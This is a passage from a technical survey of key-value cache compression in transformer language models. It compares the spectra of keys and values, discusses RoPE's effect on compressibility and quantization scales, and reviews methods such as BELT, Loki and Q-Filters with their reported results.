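This test is limited because it compares each channel of one head with the same-numbered channel of another, and that pairing is partly arbitrary. Rotating a rotary pair by a fixed angle in both the queries and keys of one head leaves every attention score unchanged, but it changes how that head's keys line up with those of other heads. A flat head spectrum therefore rules out sharing in the model's own coordinates, but the heads may still use overlapping information.

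Placing the heads side by side avoids the problem, because it doesn't match channels across heads. For the eight heads of the same Mistral layer, this gives a matrix with 1,024 columns. Over 1,024 tokens, 89 directions were enough for an error of 20%, and 225 for 10%. When each head had its own directions, a 20% error took about 38 per head on average across the model, or roughly 300 for eight heads. The heads' keys therefore vary across tokens in overlapping ways, even though they occupy different channels.

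For the same arrangement of Mistral's keys, *KV-CoRE*'s figures imply an effective rank of 430 to 460. This is higher than the previous estimate because *KV-CoRE* doesn't square the singular values, so the many small ones count for more, and because it measures entire datasets instead of one passage.

Part of the overlap comes from each head's mean key vector, which differs between heads but is the same for every token. Concatenating the heads' keys joins these means into one long vector, which needs to be stored only once and has the same coefficient for every token. One direction can therefore hold the means of every head in the layer.

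Krishnan and Schulz compared different groupings of heads at a quarter of the original storage. In Mistral, the key error was 24.2% with separate heads, 16.8% with four heads of a layer side by side, and 15.8% with all heads of four neighbouring layers side by side. The figure for separate heads comes from another experiment, so its comparison with the others is approximate. Most of the gain seems to come from joining heads within a layer.

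Adding neighbouring layers helps less. In Llama-2-13B it reduced the error from 19.2% to 17.6%. In Mistral, at half the storage, it didn't help, with an error of 9.9% compared with 9.6% for four heads. Layers share some information about how tokens differ, but their key matrices are far from interchangeable.

### Why RoPE flattens the spectrum

Before RoPE, a direction can combine channels from several rotary pairs. RoPE turns those pairs at different speeds, so keys that pointed in the same direction no longer do. Let $M$ be the average of $k_t k_t^\top$ before RoPE. If the content of the keys is unrelated to their positions, the average after RoPE is approximately

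$$\bar M = \frac1n \sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t M R_t^\top .$$

Over a text long enough for the pairs to complete many turns and drift out of phase, the parts of $M$ that link different pairs average to zero in the sum, and the energy within each pair divides equally between its two directions.

For example, suppose every pre-RoPE key is a multiple of $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, where the first two channels form one fast pair and the last two form another. These keys have rank one. After RoPE has rotated both pairs through many turns, four directions each hold a quarter of the energy.

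Under this assumption, RoPE can only flatten the spectrum, because the top $r$ eigenvalues of an average of rotated matrices can't add up to more than those of the original matrix. The flattening is incomplete in practice because some channel pairs rotate slowly. With 128 channels and a base of 10,000, 15 of the 64 pairs turn by less than one radian over 1,024 tokens, so they largely keep their original directions.

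In some of the models Singhania and colleagues tested, RoPE didn't raise the average rank. Centring may explain these exceptions. After RoPE, it removes only the static part of the shared key vector, so the rotating part counts as variance. If the rotating part is large and lies in only a few dimension pairs, it can raise the top components' share of the variance and lower the rank, even though RoPE has spread out the residuals.

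#### The cost in storage

The effect on compression is large. Krishnan and Schulz compressed keys from before and after RoPE to the same size, using a method that lets heads share both token patterns and channel directions. The errors for passages of 1,024 tokens were:

| Storage relative to the original | Mistral-7B, before RoPE | Mistral-7B, after RoPE | Llama-2-13B, before RoPE | Llama-2-13B, after RoPE |
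|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 13.1% | 21.2% | 14.1% | 23.1% |
| One quarter | 19.8% | 29.6% | 21.7% | 31.8% |
| One eighth | 24.3% | 36.3% | 25.5% | 36.0% |

Over all the sizes tested, the error was 41% to 64% higher after RoPE. The paper calls this increase in error a loss of compressibility. In both models, pre-RoPE keys compressed to a quarter of their original size were more accurate than post-RoPE keys compressed to half.

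The method also chooses how to divide its storage between tokens and channels, and a poor choice could have made RoPE look worse than it is. Reusing the division chosen for pre-RoPE keys on the post-RoPE keys widened the gap, so the method's choices were partly making up for the effect of the rotation.

RoPE affects the patterns across tokens more than the channel directions. In Mistral, with four layers stacked together, the eight strongest token patterns held 82.5% of the key energy before RoPE and 65.3% after. The share held by the eight strongest channel directions fell only from 38.9% to 33.2%.

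The shared key vectors probably explain part of this difference. Before RoPE, one constant pattern across tokens accounts for the means of all 32 heads in a group. After RoPE, each mean rotates with position, so a constant pattern accounts only for the static parts. The channel directions had less low-rank structure for RoPE to disrupt, because the 32 means already pointed in many directions.

All these tests used texts of 1,024 tokens. In longer texts, slower pairs also turn through large angles, so the effect of rotation would probably grow, as the rotating part of the shared vector does in Qwen3-4B.

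#### Why caches don't simply store pre-RoPE keys

Storing the keys before RoPE gives the lower error, but makes reading them more expensive. Suppose $W_K$ is approximately $BA$, where $A$ reduces the input to a short vector $z_j = A x_j$ and $B$ expands it into a key. Without RoPE, the dot product is

$$q_i^\top B z_j = (B^\top q_i)^\top z_j .$$

Without RoPE, the model can compute $B^\top q_i$ once and compare it with all the short vectors $z_j$ in the cache. With RoPE, the dot product becomes $q_i^\top R_{j-i} B z_j$, where the rotation between the query and $B$ differs for every cached token. The model therefore has to expand and rotate each key again whenever it generates a token, or do equivalent work on the query for every distance.

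Zhou, Song and colleagues (2025), in *EliteKV*, avoid this by rotating only some of the pairs. For each head, they first compute the attention scores with all pairs rotated. They then add pairs one at a time, choosing the one whose rotation brings the scores closest to the originals. In Llama-2-7B, the eight best pairs differ between heads. Most heads rely mainly on medium frequencies, and the heads that rely on fast pairs are mostly in early layers.

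The other pairs no longer rotate, so their channels can be computed from a short vector. *EliteKV* uses one such vector per layer, shared by the values and the unrotated key channels of all heads. Each head can expand this vector in its own way, so the method relies on the same kind of overlap as placing heads side by side.

Removing the rotations changes the model, so Zhou and colleagues trained it further, on less than 0.6% as much text as in its original training. The cache then took up a quarter of its original space, and performance was close to that of the unmodified model. This shows that the heads of a layer can work from a much smaller set of shared features if most of their channels don't have to rotate. Because of the extra training, the result doesn't give the rank of the original keys.

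## How values differ from keys

Large entries stay in the same few channels in keys but not in values, and the energy of values spreads over more directions. The evidence for these two differences comes from different experiments.

### Large entries without fixed channels

Liu and colleagues saw no clear outlier pattern in values. *KVQuant* reports both outlier channels and outlier tokens in the values of LLaMA-7B, though they are less extreme than the outlier channels of the keys. The two descriptions mostly agree, because *KVQuant* also found no fixed pattern in where the large value entries fall. About 99% of the entries in both keys and values lie within a small part of the full range, so values do have extreme entries, but they have no set of channels that are extreme for nearly every token.

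Rounding errors suggest that values, unlike keys, don't have a few channels that are always much larger than the rest. Such channels make per-channel scales far more accurate than per-token scales, and for keys, per-channel scales cut the relative error by two thirds. For the values of Llama-2-13B, Liu and colleagues measured an error of 4.57 with per-token scales and 3.73 with per-channel scales, a reduction of only 18%. This small advantage fits the mild outlier channels that *KVQuant* describes.

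Cheong and colleagues found a similar contrast in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, when they measured how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes in each channel instead of how large the channel is. They used a text of 2,048 tokens and, for each head, divided the standard deviation of this sensitivity across channels by its mean. The ratio averaged 0.841 for keys and 0.176 for values, and it was lower for values in every layer. Value channels were also more weakly correlated with one another, with an average correlation of 0.067 compared with 0.136 for keys.

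### Why values need one scale per token

Per-channel scales for values severely degrade the model's output, as seen in the two-bit CoQA scores of Llama-2-13B, even though their reconstruction error is slightly lower than that of per-token scales. In *KVQuant*'s three-bit tests, switching the values from per-token to per-channel scales raises the perplexity of LLaMA-7B from 7.05 to 223.

Once attention combines the values, per-channel scales produce much larger errors than per-token scales. Liu and colleagues measured a relative error in the attention output of 3.55 with per-token scales and 49.89 with per-channel scales, about 14 times as much. They attribute this to sparse attention. The output is a weighted sum of values, and most tokens have weights close to zero, so errors in their values hardly affect it. A per-token scale rounds each token independently, whereas with a per-channel scale,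 a large entry in an unimportant token makes the rounding coarser for the important tokens in its group.

The following values for three tokens with three channels illustrate the effect:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 1 & -6 & 9 \\ 3 & 9 & -6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Because the matrix is symmetric, two-bit quantization gives the same total error with one scale per token as with one scale per channel. With one scale per token, the first row has levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 and is recovered exactly, but the 1 in the second row becomes −1 and the 3 in the third row becomes 4. With one scale per channel, both errors occur in the first row, which becomes (0, −1, 4).

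Suppose the attention weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The exact output is (0.2, 1.05, 2.85). Per-token rounding gives (0.15, 1.05, 2.85), and per-channel rounding gives (0.2, −0.75, 3.75), an error 40 times as large. If the second token has the weight of 0.9 instead, per-token rounding has the larger error, 1.75 compared with 0.11 for per-channel rounding. The values are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the attention weights.

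The reversal also shows that sparse attention can't be the whole explanation. If the rounding errors are independent, the expected squared error in one output channel is about

$$\frac{1}{12} \sum_j \alpha_j^2 s_j^2 ,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of token $j$ and $s_j$ is the spacing between the levels used for its entry. If all tokens had values of similar range, the spacing would be similar under both schemes, and so would the output error, however sparse the attention. Per-token scales have a large advantage only if the tokens with the most weight tend to have small values.

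Attention sinks probably meet this condition. *OScaR* found that these tokens have unusually short values as well as short keys. Suppose the ordinary entries in a channel range from −1 to 1. The two-bit levels are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1, so a sink's entry near zero shifts by about 0.33. If a head gives the sink 90% of its weight, its output in that channel should be close to zero but is off by about 0.3. The sink's value would be stored almost exactly if it had its own scale. Neither Liu and colleagues nor *KVQuant* tested whether protecting the sinks' values would close the gap.

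*KVQuant* suggests another possible cause. Each value channel contributes to only one coordinate of a head's output, so a coarse scale for that channel concentrates the error in that coordinate, which may do more harm in later layers than error that is spread out. This is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't rule out the effect of the sinks.

### Flatter spectra

Krishnan and Schulz compared the singular values of keys and values in layer 15 of Mistral-7B over 1,024 tokens. The last column shows what completely flat spectra would give.

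| Measure | Keys | Values | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads side by side, directions for 10% error (of 1,024) | 225 | 576 | 1,014 |
| Heads side by side, directions for 20% error | 89 | 382 | 984 |
| Shared channel directions for 10% error (of 128) | 100 | 126 | 127 |
| Shared channel directions for 20% error | 69 | 118 | 123 |
| Largest singular value ÷ smallest, shared channel directions | 28.2 | 2.7 | 1 |

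When all eight heads share one set of 128 channel directions, the value spectrum is nearly flat. The strongest direction holds about 2.4% of the energy, compared with about 12% for keys. Values still have some structure across heads, because when the heads are concatenated, 576 of the 1,024 directions are enough to reconstruct the values with 10% error.

Values are also harder than keys to approximate within single heads using the same number of directions. Across the whole model, keeping 57 directions per head leaves an error of 42.1% for values and 13.9% for keys. A flat spectrum would leave 74.5%, so each head's values do favour some directions. These directions seem to differ between heads, which would explain why the shared spectrum looks flat.

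Keys can be compressed with less error than values under several methods. Krishnan and Schulz applied four kinds of tensor decomposition to Mistral-7B and all but one, which exceeded their memory, to Llama-2-13B. At equal storage, the median ratio of value error to key error was about 2.4, and it stayed between 1.7 and 3.2 across models, methods and amounts of storage.

Part of this gap comes from the shared key vector, because the decompositions don't subtract the mean. If that vector held 70% of the key energy in Mistral, as it does in some other models, and the approximation kept it exactly, the key error of 13.9% would rise to 25% when measured against the keys with their mean subtracted. The ratio of value error to key error would fall from 3.0 to about 1.7, assuming the values have no large mean. Singhania and colleagues did subtract the mean from the keys and still found a much lower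 rank for keys than for values, so the shared vector can't explain the whole difference.

RoPE narrows the gap further because it raises the key error by 41% to 64% and does not change the values. A value-to-key error ratio of 2.4 would fall to between 1.5 and 1.7.

#### Other models and exceptions

Chen and colleagues found the same order in the normalized effective ranks of newer models. The last column shows the result for values divided by the result for keys on the same English dataset.

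| Model | Values, English datasets | Values, other languages | Values ÷ keys, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.71–0.73 | 0.58–0.64 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74–0.76 | 0.61–0.67 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.73–0.77 | 0.59–0.68 | 1.7–1.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.57–0.62 | 0.41–0.52 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 0.87–0.90 | 0.77–0.81 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.43–0.47 | 0.36–0.40 | 1.3–1.4 |

Values have a higher normalized rank than keys in the same model, but that rank isn't always high. The values of Gemma-1.1-7B, for example, use a smaller share of their dimensions than the keys of Gemma-1.1-2B.

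The paper states that keys have the lower rank for every model and dataset, but its table contains one exception among 133 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on Dutch questions, the rank is 0.116 for keys and 0.108 for values. This is weak evidence of a real reversal because that model's results contain inconsistencies and the other languages show the usual order.

Krishnan and Schulz's results contain two other reversals. When they compressed Llama-2-13B to half its size with one of their methods, the error was 14.5% for keys and 12.5% for values. The keys and values shared one storage budget, and the method allocated more of it to the values. The second reversal is in the overlap between layers. In Mistral, removing one of the four layer directions in a group causes an error of at least 41% for values, compared with 46% for keys. Values may be slightly more redundant across layers, but the same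 result would occur if one layer in a group had smaller values than the others.

### The usual explanation and its limits

Krishnan and Schulz attribute the flatter spectra of values to the different roles of keys and values. Keys only need to distinguish tokens in dot products with queries, and a small number of directions may be enough for this. Values go into the attention output, so they need many directions to preserve content under any set of attention weights.

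The learned matrices fit this explanation. In Mistral, the largest singular value of $W_K$ is about 36 times the smallest, compared with about 6 times for $W_V$. In nearly every layer of both models, it also takes more directions to capture 90% of the energy of $W_V$ than to capture 90% of the energy of $W_K$.

In these models, keys before RoPE and values are $W_K x$ and $W_V x$ for the same input $x$, so any difference between them must come from the two matrices. The matrices' spectra are therefore not independent evidence of that difference. They locate it in the weights but don't explain why training produced it.

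The explanation also doesn't require a flat spectrum. The model multiplies a head's attention output by an output matrix $W_O$, so a token's content reaches the next step only through the product $W_O W_V$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W_O M^{-1})(M W_V) = W_O W_V .$$

Preserving content requires many directions, but they need not have equal energy, so the flatness of the value spectrum must also depend on how training divides scale between $W_V$ and $W_O$. For example, multiplying a value channel by 100 and dividing the matching column of $W_O$ by 100 leaves the model's outputs unchanged but gives the values an outlier channel and a steep spectrum.

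Alternatively, training may change $W_V$ less than $W_K$. In a random matrix with the dimensions of Mistral's value projection, 1,024 by 4,096, the largest singular value is about three times the smallest. The ratio is 6 for $W_V$, which is much closer to the random value than the 36 for $W_K$. This evidence is only suggestive, because a matrix can change a lot during training and still have a fairly flat spectrum.

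Nor does the explanation mean that keys lack the content found in values. Delgado, Hazard and colleagues (2026), in *LowRAM*, use an identity from an earlier method called Slim Attention. In models without grouped queries, the keys of all heads in a layer typically have as many channels together as the input. If $W_K$ is then invertible, the joined keys $k$ determine the input, and so also the values:

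$$v = W_V W_K^{-1} k .$$

In such a layer, keys and values contain exactly the same information but differ in how much energy each part of it has. Some of the information may lie in key directions that are too weak to affect most attention scores but can still be used to recover the values. With grouped queries, $W_K$ produces fewer channels than the input has, so the identity no longer holds exactly.

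### Compressing the two halves differently

The simplest way to use this difference is to give values more storage. Krishnan and Schulz compressed Mistral's cache to a quarter of its size using Tucker decomposition, which lets heads share both token patterns and channel directions. With equal storage for keys and values, the errors were 15.3% for keys and 45.1% for values. Optimizing the split to minimize total error moved some storage from keys to values, and the errors became 21.7% and 35.7%.

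Cheong and colleagues concentrate on the keys instead. Their method stores each group of eight channels as an entry in a codebook, using about 1.25 bits per number. For keys, it weights each channel by the size of the queries and groups channels that vary together. For values, it simply groups neighbouring channels. Applying similar steps to the values of Llama-3.1-8B lowered perplexity only from 8.456 to 8.421, as one would expect if value channels matter about equally and are weakly correlated.

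*LowRAM* goes further and uses a different kind of compression for each half. For keys, it finds low-rank directions shared by groups of neighbouring layers. For values, it trains a small neural network for each head to predict a token's value from its pre-RoPE key:

$$\hat v = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 k + b_1) + b_2 + W_{\text{lin}}\, k .$$

The network learns from the prompt's own tokens, and the cache stores the network's parameters in place of most values. For the tokens whose values the network predicts worst, the cache also stores the difference between the true and predicted values.

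Delgado and colleagues chose to predict values from the keys of the same layer after comparing several alternatives on Mistral-7B at a third of the original storage. This preserved more task performance than predicting values from the previous layer. Predicting keys generally preserved less performance than predicting values.

To isolate the effect on values, they left the keys of Llama-3.1-8B uncompressed and compared prediction with the low-rank method that *LowRAM* uses for keys. The table gives scores on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, and LongBench, which uses more realistic documents. Each score is a percentage of the original model's.

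| Value storage | RULER, predicted | RULER, low-rank | LongBench, predicted | LongBench, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.4 | 95.0 |
| One third | 99.6 | 99.7 | 100.4 | 95.3 |
| One quarter | 98.2 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 95.8 |

Prediction is clearly better on LongBench, while the low-rank method is slightly ahead on RULER at the smaller sizes. With keys and values together compressed to a quarter of their original size, *LowRAM* kept between 93.9% and 100.1% of the original scores across three models and both benchmarks. For Qwen3.5-4B, these figures cover only the layers with a conventional cache.

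Recovering values from keys took more than a simple rule in these results. In an ablation on Mistral-7B with the values compressed to a third of their size, the full method kept 99.0% of the LongBench score. Replacing the network with a linear map reduced this to 57.5%, and leaving out the stored corrections reduced it to 64.9%. Sharing one network across all heads in a layer reduced it to 79.5%, so the relation between keys and values differs from head to head. The network also has to be trained on each prompt, and the best results took up to 300 training steps.

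The corrections take up a large part of the storage. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, a quarter of one head's value storage is about 131,000 numbers. The network without its linear part takes up 33,000 of these, which leaves room for corrections to roughly 750 tokens, or 18% of the prompt.

The choice of tokens to correct affects accuracy. In a test where Llama-3.1-8B had to find one fact among similar ones, correcting the worst-predicted tokens gave 98% accuracy, while correcting the same number of random tokens gave less than 40%. The network was trained for only two steps in this test, so accuracy depended more on the corrections than usual.

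Low-rank approximation works surprisingly well for values, given how flat their spectra are. In Krishnan and Schulz's tests on Mistral, the same kind of low-rank approximation left a value error of about 37% at a quarter of the total storage. In Llama-3.1-8B, low-rank values at a quarter of their size lowered the score by less than 5% on either benchmark. The models and storage rules differ, but a large value error evidently need not hurt performance much.

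Delgado and colleagues suggest that key errors are more harmful than value errors because they change which tokens receive attention. Cheong and colleagues' derivation shows why value errors have a more limited effect. An error $\delta$ in a token's value changes the head's contribution to the layer's output by $\alpha\, W_O\, \delta$, where $\alpha$ is the token's attention weight, so a weight of 0.001 shrinks the error's effect by a factor of 1,000. An error in the token's key can change the weight itself. If it raises the attention score by 5, the weight grows from 0.001 to about 0.13, and a token that the head should have ignored now contributes substantially to the output.

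## Which key directions affect the attention scores

The damage from a key error depends on the queries as well as on the size of the error. If compression changes a key by $e$, the key's score with a query $q$ changes by $q \cdot e/\sqrt d$. Averaged over queries, the squared change is

$$\frac1d\,\mathbb{E}\big[(q\cdot e)^2\big] = \frac1d\; e^\top\, \mathbb{E}[q q^\top]\; e .$$

The matrix $\mathbb{E}[qq^\top]$ holds the second moments of the queries. Its diagonal entry for a channel is the mean squared query entry in that channel. With RoPE, $q$ is the query after rotation by the distance between the query and key tokens. A key error in a direction where queries are small hardly changes any score, however much the keys vary in that direction.

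### High variance with little effect

A head with two channels and no RoPE might have keys with mean zero and variances of 9 and 1, and queries with second moments of 0.01 and 4. If queries and keys are unrelated, dropping the first channel changes the dot product by a mean square of 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, and dropping the second changes it by 1 × 4 = 4. PCA on the keys keeps the first channel because it holds 90% of the variance, and drops the second, even though dropping the second produces a mean squared change 44 times as large.

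Dropping the wrong channel can reverse the ranking of two keys. The query (0.1, 2) has a dot product of −1.7 with the key (3, −1) and 1.7 with the key (−3, 1), so the second key scores higher. Without the second channel, the dot products are 0.3 and −0.3, and the first key scores higher.

Multiplying the keys by the square root of the query second-moment matrix before running PCA avoids this. In the example, the factors are 0.1 and 2, so the channels' standard deviations change from 3 and 1 to 0.3 and 2, and PCA keeps the second channel.

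Key variance is also partly arbitrary. If a model's weights made both key channels of a rotary pair ten times larger and the matching query channels ten times smaller, every score would stay the same, but the variance of the keys in that pair would rise a hundredfold and PCA would rank the pair much higher. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of rescaling to flatten outlier channels.

Singhania and colleagues justify PCA on keys with a bound. For a key matrix $K$ and its approximation $\hat K$,

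$$\lVert q K^\top - q \hat K^\top \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert q \rVert^2 \, \lVert K - \hat K \rVert^2 .$$

PCA minimizes the right side of the inequality, which is only an upper bound on the squared score error on the left. For the query (0.1, 2) and the two keys above, dropping the first channel gives a squared error of 0.09 per key and a bound of 36.09. Dropping the second gives a smaller bound of 4.01 but a larger squared error of 4 per key. Singhania and colleagues acknowledge that another transformation might approximate the scores better. They tried PCA on keys from before and after RoPE, but neither version uses the queries.

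### Weighting channels by the queries

Real queries differ in size from channel to channel, as Cheong and colleagues showed for one head of Llama-3.1-8B. To use this difference, they pair each query in a sample text with the keys it can attend to, undo the key's rotation, and average the squared query entries in each channel. Each channel's weight is the square root of this average. They multiply the keys by these weights before compressing them and divide by the weights when reading them back.

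These weights use only the diagonal of the second-moment matrix, so they don't account for errors that cancel between channels. For the query (1, 1), the key error (0.1, −0.1) leaves the dot product unchanged, while (0.1, 0.1) changes it by 0.2. Diagonal weights give both errors the same penalty. The full matrix would distinguish them, but it would mix channels from different rotary pairs, and Cheong and colleagues wanted to keep the pairs intact so that applying RoPE would still take little compute.

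The weighting reduced both the score error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the compressed attention weights differ from the original ones. On six benchmarks, the complete method averaged 59.2, compared with 53.3 for the best competing method and 63.9 without compression. Its gain over the best competing method also reflects changes to how it scales tokens and groups channels, so the score error and KL divergence are better evidence for the weighting itself.

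### Score errors that the softmax ignores

A method that minimizes the score error may still reduce errors that have little or no effect on the attention weights. If all of a query's scores rise by 1, the squared error is large but the attention weights stay the same. Errors on tokens with almost no weight also do little harm, as long as the errors are small.

Let $p$ be a query's attention weights and $h$ the errors in its scores. For small errors, the KL divergence between the original and the changed weights is about

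$$\tfrac12\, h^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big) h \;=\; \tfrac12\Big(\sum_j p_j h_j^2 - \Big(\sum_j p_j h_j\Big)^2\Big).$$

The expression in the large brackets is the variance of the score errors when each token counts in proportion to its attention weight. The matrix $\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ is the curvature of the softmax. For three tokens with weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, it ranks errors quite differently from the plain sum of squares:

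| Score errors | Sum of squares | Weighted variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.090 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.082 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.010 |

*BELT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this curvature to choose which key directions to keep. It replaces $W_K$ with a product of two smaller matrices and caches the short vector between them. For a single query, how much an error in $W_K$ matters depends on the query and on how the input vectors of the attended tokens differ from one another. Removing a direction that only separates tokens that receive little attention has little effect, even if the keys vary a lot along it.

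Each query has its own curvature, but the method uses one factorization of $W_K$ for all queries. It therefore sums the losses over sample text and approximates the total with one matrix for the query side and one for the input side. An ordinary SVD of the weighted $W_K$ then gives the best low-rank version under that approximation. The calculation includes the RoPE rotations and, for grouped queries, sums the losses over all query heads that share a key head.

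The approximation holds only for small errors. If the score of the token with weight 0.01 rises by 5, the formula gives a divergence of 0.12, but the true value is 0.86 because the token now receives 60% of the attention. Liu and colleagues point out this risk. They also note that the divergence ignores the values, so a shift of attention between two tokens with similar values can count as much as a shift that changes the output.

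#### Gains over plain reconstruction

Two of the methods in the comparison, ERC-SVD and SVD-LLM, minimize errors in a layer's weights or outputs without accounting for the softmax. A third, A3, approximates the scores before the softmax. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when each method removes 50% or 70% of the cache. The RULER texts are 16,000 tokens long.

| Method | Perplexity, 50% removed | Perplexity, 70% removed | RULER, 50% removed | RULER, 70% removed |
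|---|---|---|---|---|
| BELT | 7.12 | 8.54 | 95.2 | 74.2 |
| ERC-SVD | 8.05 | 13.65 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| SVD-LLM | 8.31 | 14.75 | 92.9 | 50.2 |
| A3 | 44.68 | 240.31 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

The uncompressed model has a perplexity of 6.75 and a RULER score of 96.2. The gap is larger for Qwen3-32B with 70% of the cache removed. On LongBench, BELT scores 40.2, compared with 16.9 for the next best method and 46.9 for the uncompressed model.

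Some of BELT's advantage comes from learning how many directions to keep for each key and value head, rather than from the curvature. When Liu and colleagues kept BELT's directions but gave every head the same fraction, perplexity was 7.66 with 50% removed and 14.33 with 70% removed. At 50%, this is still better than ERC-SVD and SVD-LLM, but at 70% it falls between them, so most of the advantage there comes from the allocation. The ablations vary the allocation while keeping the directions fixed, and none of them changes only how BELT weights key errors.

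A3's failure is puzzling, because approximating the scores should matter more than approximating the keys. RoPE may be part of the reason. A3 starts from a single matrix that turns the input vectors of two tokens into a score, but with RoPE that matrix changes with the distance between the tokens. A3's result is therefore weak evidence against weighting key errors by the queries.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used BELT to compress the keys of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not the values. By the storage figures they report, the larger reduction kept about 32 of 128 directions per key head on average. Perplexity rose from 6.75 to 7.46, and average accuracy on six short tasks fell from 68.8% to 66.8%. With about 50 directions, accuracy was 68.7%. Both counts are well below the 80 or so principal components that Singhania and colleagues needed for 90% of the variance in similar models.

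Short tasks may not reveal all of the damage. With 70% of keys and values removed, the Llama model still found a single item hidden in a long text 100% of the time in the easiest version of the task. When the text consisted of many similar items, its accuracy fell from 100% to 8.6%. Qwen3-32B kept 99.4% on the same test, so not every model has this loss. The Llama result doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the keys, but the discarded key directions probably matter for separating near-identical tokens.

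### Ranking tokens with part of each key

The number of directions needed depends on the task. A method that only finds candidate tokens needs to rank the relevant ones near the top. If three tokens have scores of 6, 5 and 0, the approximate scores 3, 2.5 and 0 still give the right order. Reproducing the attention weights requires more accuracy. The exact scores give the first token 2.7 times the weight of the second, but the approximate ones give it only 1.6 times. Explaining why the head gives the first token the most weight requires more than either, because one has to know which property of the token raised its score.

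BELT aims to reproduce the weights, since the model uses its approximate keys for the final attention output. Loki, the method of Singhania and colleagues, uses short keys only to find candidates. Before generation, it runs sample text through the model and computes the principal components of each head's keys. At each step, it then does the following:

1. It rotates the new query and key onto the principal components and adds the whole rotated key to the cache.
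2. It computes an approximate score for every cached token from the first 25% to 50% of the coordinates.
3. It selects the 12.5% to 25% of tokens with the highest approximate scores.
4. It recomputes the scores of the selected tokens with all coordinates, applies the softmax to them, and averages their values.

The last step corrects most of the error from the short keys. Rotating both vectors doesn't change their full dot product, so the selected tokens have exact scores, and their weights are in the right proportion to each other. The remaining error comes from tokens that the method misses, whose weight goes to the selected tokens instead.

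The saving comes from reading less of the cache. Full attention reads every key and value. If Loki reads a fraction $f$ of each key and then the complete keys and values of a fraction $g$ of the tokens, the ideal speedup for long texts is

$$\frac{1}{f/2 + g} .$$

With both fractions at a quarter, this is 2.7. Singhania and colleagues measured an attention speedup of up to 45% over the standard HuggingFace implementation on Llama-2-13B. At this setting, accuracy fell by an average of 6.8% across eight models and six benchmarks. The cache stays the same size because the last step needs the complete keys.

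A quarter of the coordinates, or 32 in a head of 128 channels, is often enough to find the tokens that matter, even though these coordinates hold well under 90% of the variance in a typical head. This is good evidence that a few directions are enough to narrow down the candidate tokens. The experiment doesn't test whether the same 32 coordinates could reproduce the attention weights.

The first 32 principal components are not necessarily the best 32. SparQ Attention, an earlier method that inspired Loki, uses the current query to choose key channels, reading those where the query has its largest entries. These channels are scattered, so SparQ keeps a second copy of the keys to read them quickly, which increases the memory for the cache by half. Loki can always read the first coordinates as one block because principal components have a fixed order.

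### One direction for all queries

Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Filters*, reduce each key to a single number. They want to delete tokens from the cache for good, before the model knows which queries will follow, so they need a score that works for queries in general. The average dot product of a key with many queries is the dot product of the key with the mean query:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\,q \cdot k\,] = \mathbb{E}[q] \cdot k \approx \kappa\,(u \cdot k).$$

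Here $u$ is the first singular direction of the head's queries, with its sign chosen so that queries have a positive projection on average, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The approximation works if the mean query points along $u$. In the Llama models tested, queries had a clearly non-zero mean along $u$ and a mean near zero along the other singular directions.

To find $u$, the method collects 3,000 queries per head from sample text. This takes less than three minutes for a model with 70 billion parameters. Sample texts from different domains and languages give very similar directions. When the cache is full, the method deletes the keys with the lowest values of $u \cdot k$. With grouped-query attention, it averages the directions of the query heads that share a key.

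The same formula explains an earlier rule that keeps the tokens with the shortest keys. In most heads, keys point away from the mean query, so their average dot product with the queries is negative, and a longer key usually makes it more negative. The rule ignores each key's angle, which also affects $u \cdot k$.

Godey and colleagues compared both rules with real attention in Llama-3.2-1B. For each head, they ranked the tokens by the average attention weight they received from later queries and computed the Spearman correlation with each rule's ranking. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For most heads, $u \cdot k$ agreed noticeably better with real attention than key length did. Godey and colleagues plot the correlations for each head but don't report the numerical values.

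Task results are easier to judge. With the cache cut to 1/64 of its size, Llama-3.1-8B still found one hidden fact in a long text 91% of the time on average, though the method left the first two layers uncompressed. On RULER texts of 4,096 tokens, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and a cache of one eighth the size, the results were:

| How the method chooses tokens | Single item | One of several similar items | Average over all tasks |
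|---|---|---|---|
| Projection on one query direction | 71.1 | 22.9 | 56.1 |
| Attention from the end of the prompt (SnapKV) | 68.7 | 15.1 | 50.5 |
| Shortest keys | 55.9 | 8.7 | 31.3 |

The scores in the middle column are low partly because a fixed direction ranks keys by their average score across queries, so the method can drop a key that matters to only one query. For example, a key that scores 10 with one query and −1 with 99 others averages −0.89. The method would instead keep a key that scores −0.5 with every query, even though the softmax may give the first key nearly all of that one query's weight. The projection also doesn't account for distance, so it can't represent a head's preference for certain positions.

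A single key direction can identify tokens that a head tends to attend to or ignore regardless of the query. This is useful for choosing candidate tokens to keep in the cache, but it doesn't reproduce the attention weights for any particular query.

The method's effectiveness also depends on the model. Its advantage was smaller in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and early experiments with OLMo-2 failed. Godey and colleagues suspect that the causes are the biases Qwen-2.5 adds to its queries and keys, and OLMo-2's normalization of both. Neither explanation is complete, because a constant bias in the queries should, if anything, strengthen their mean, and normalized keys can still share a large vector, as they do in Qwen3.

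### Choosing blocks of similar keys

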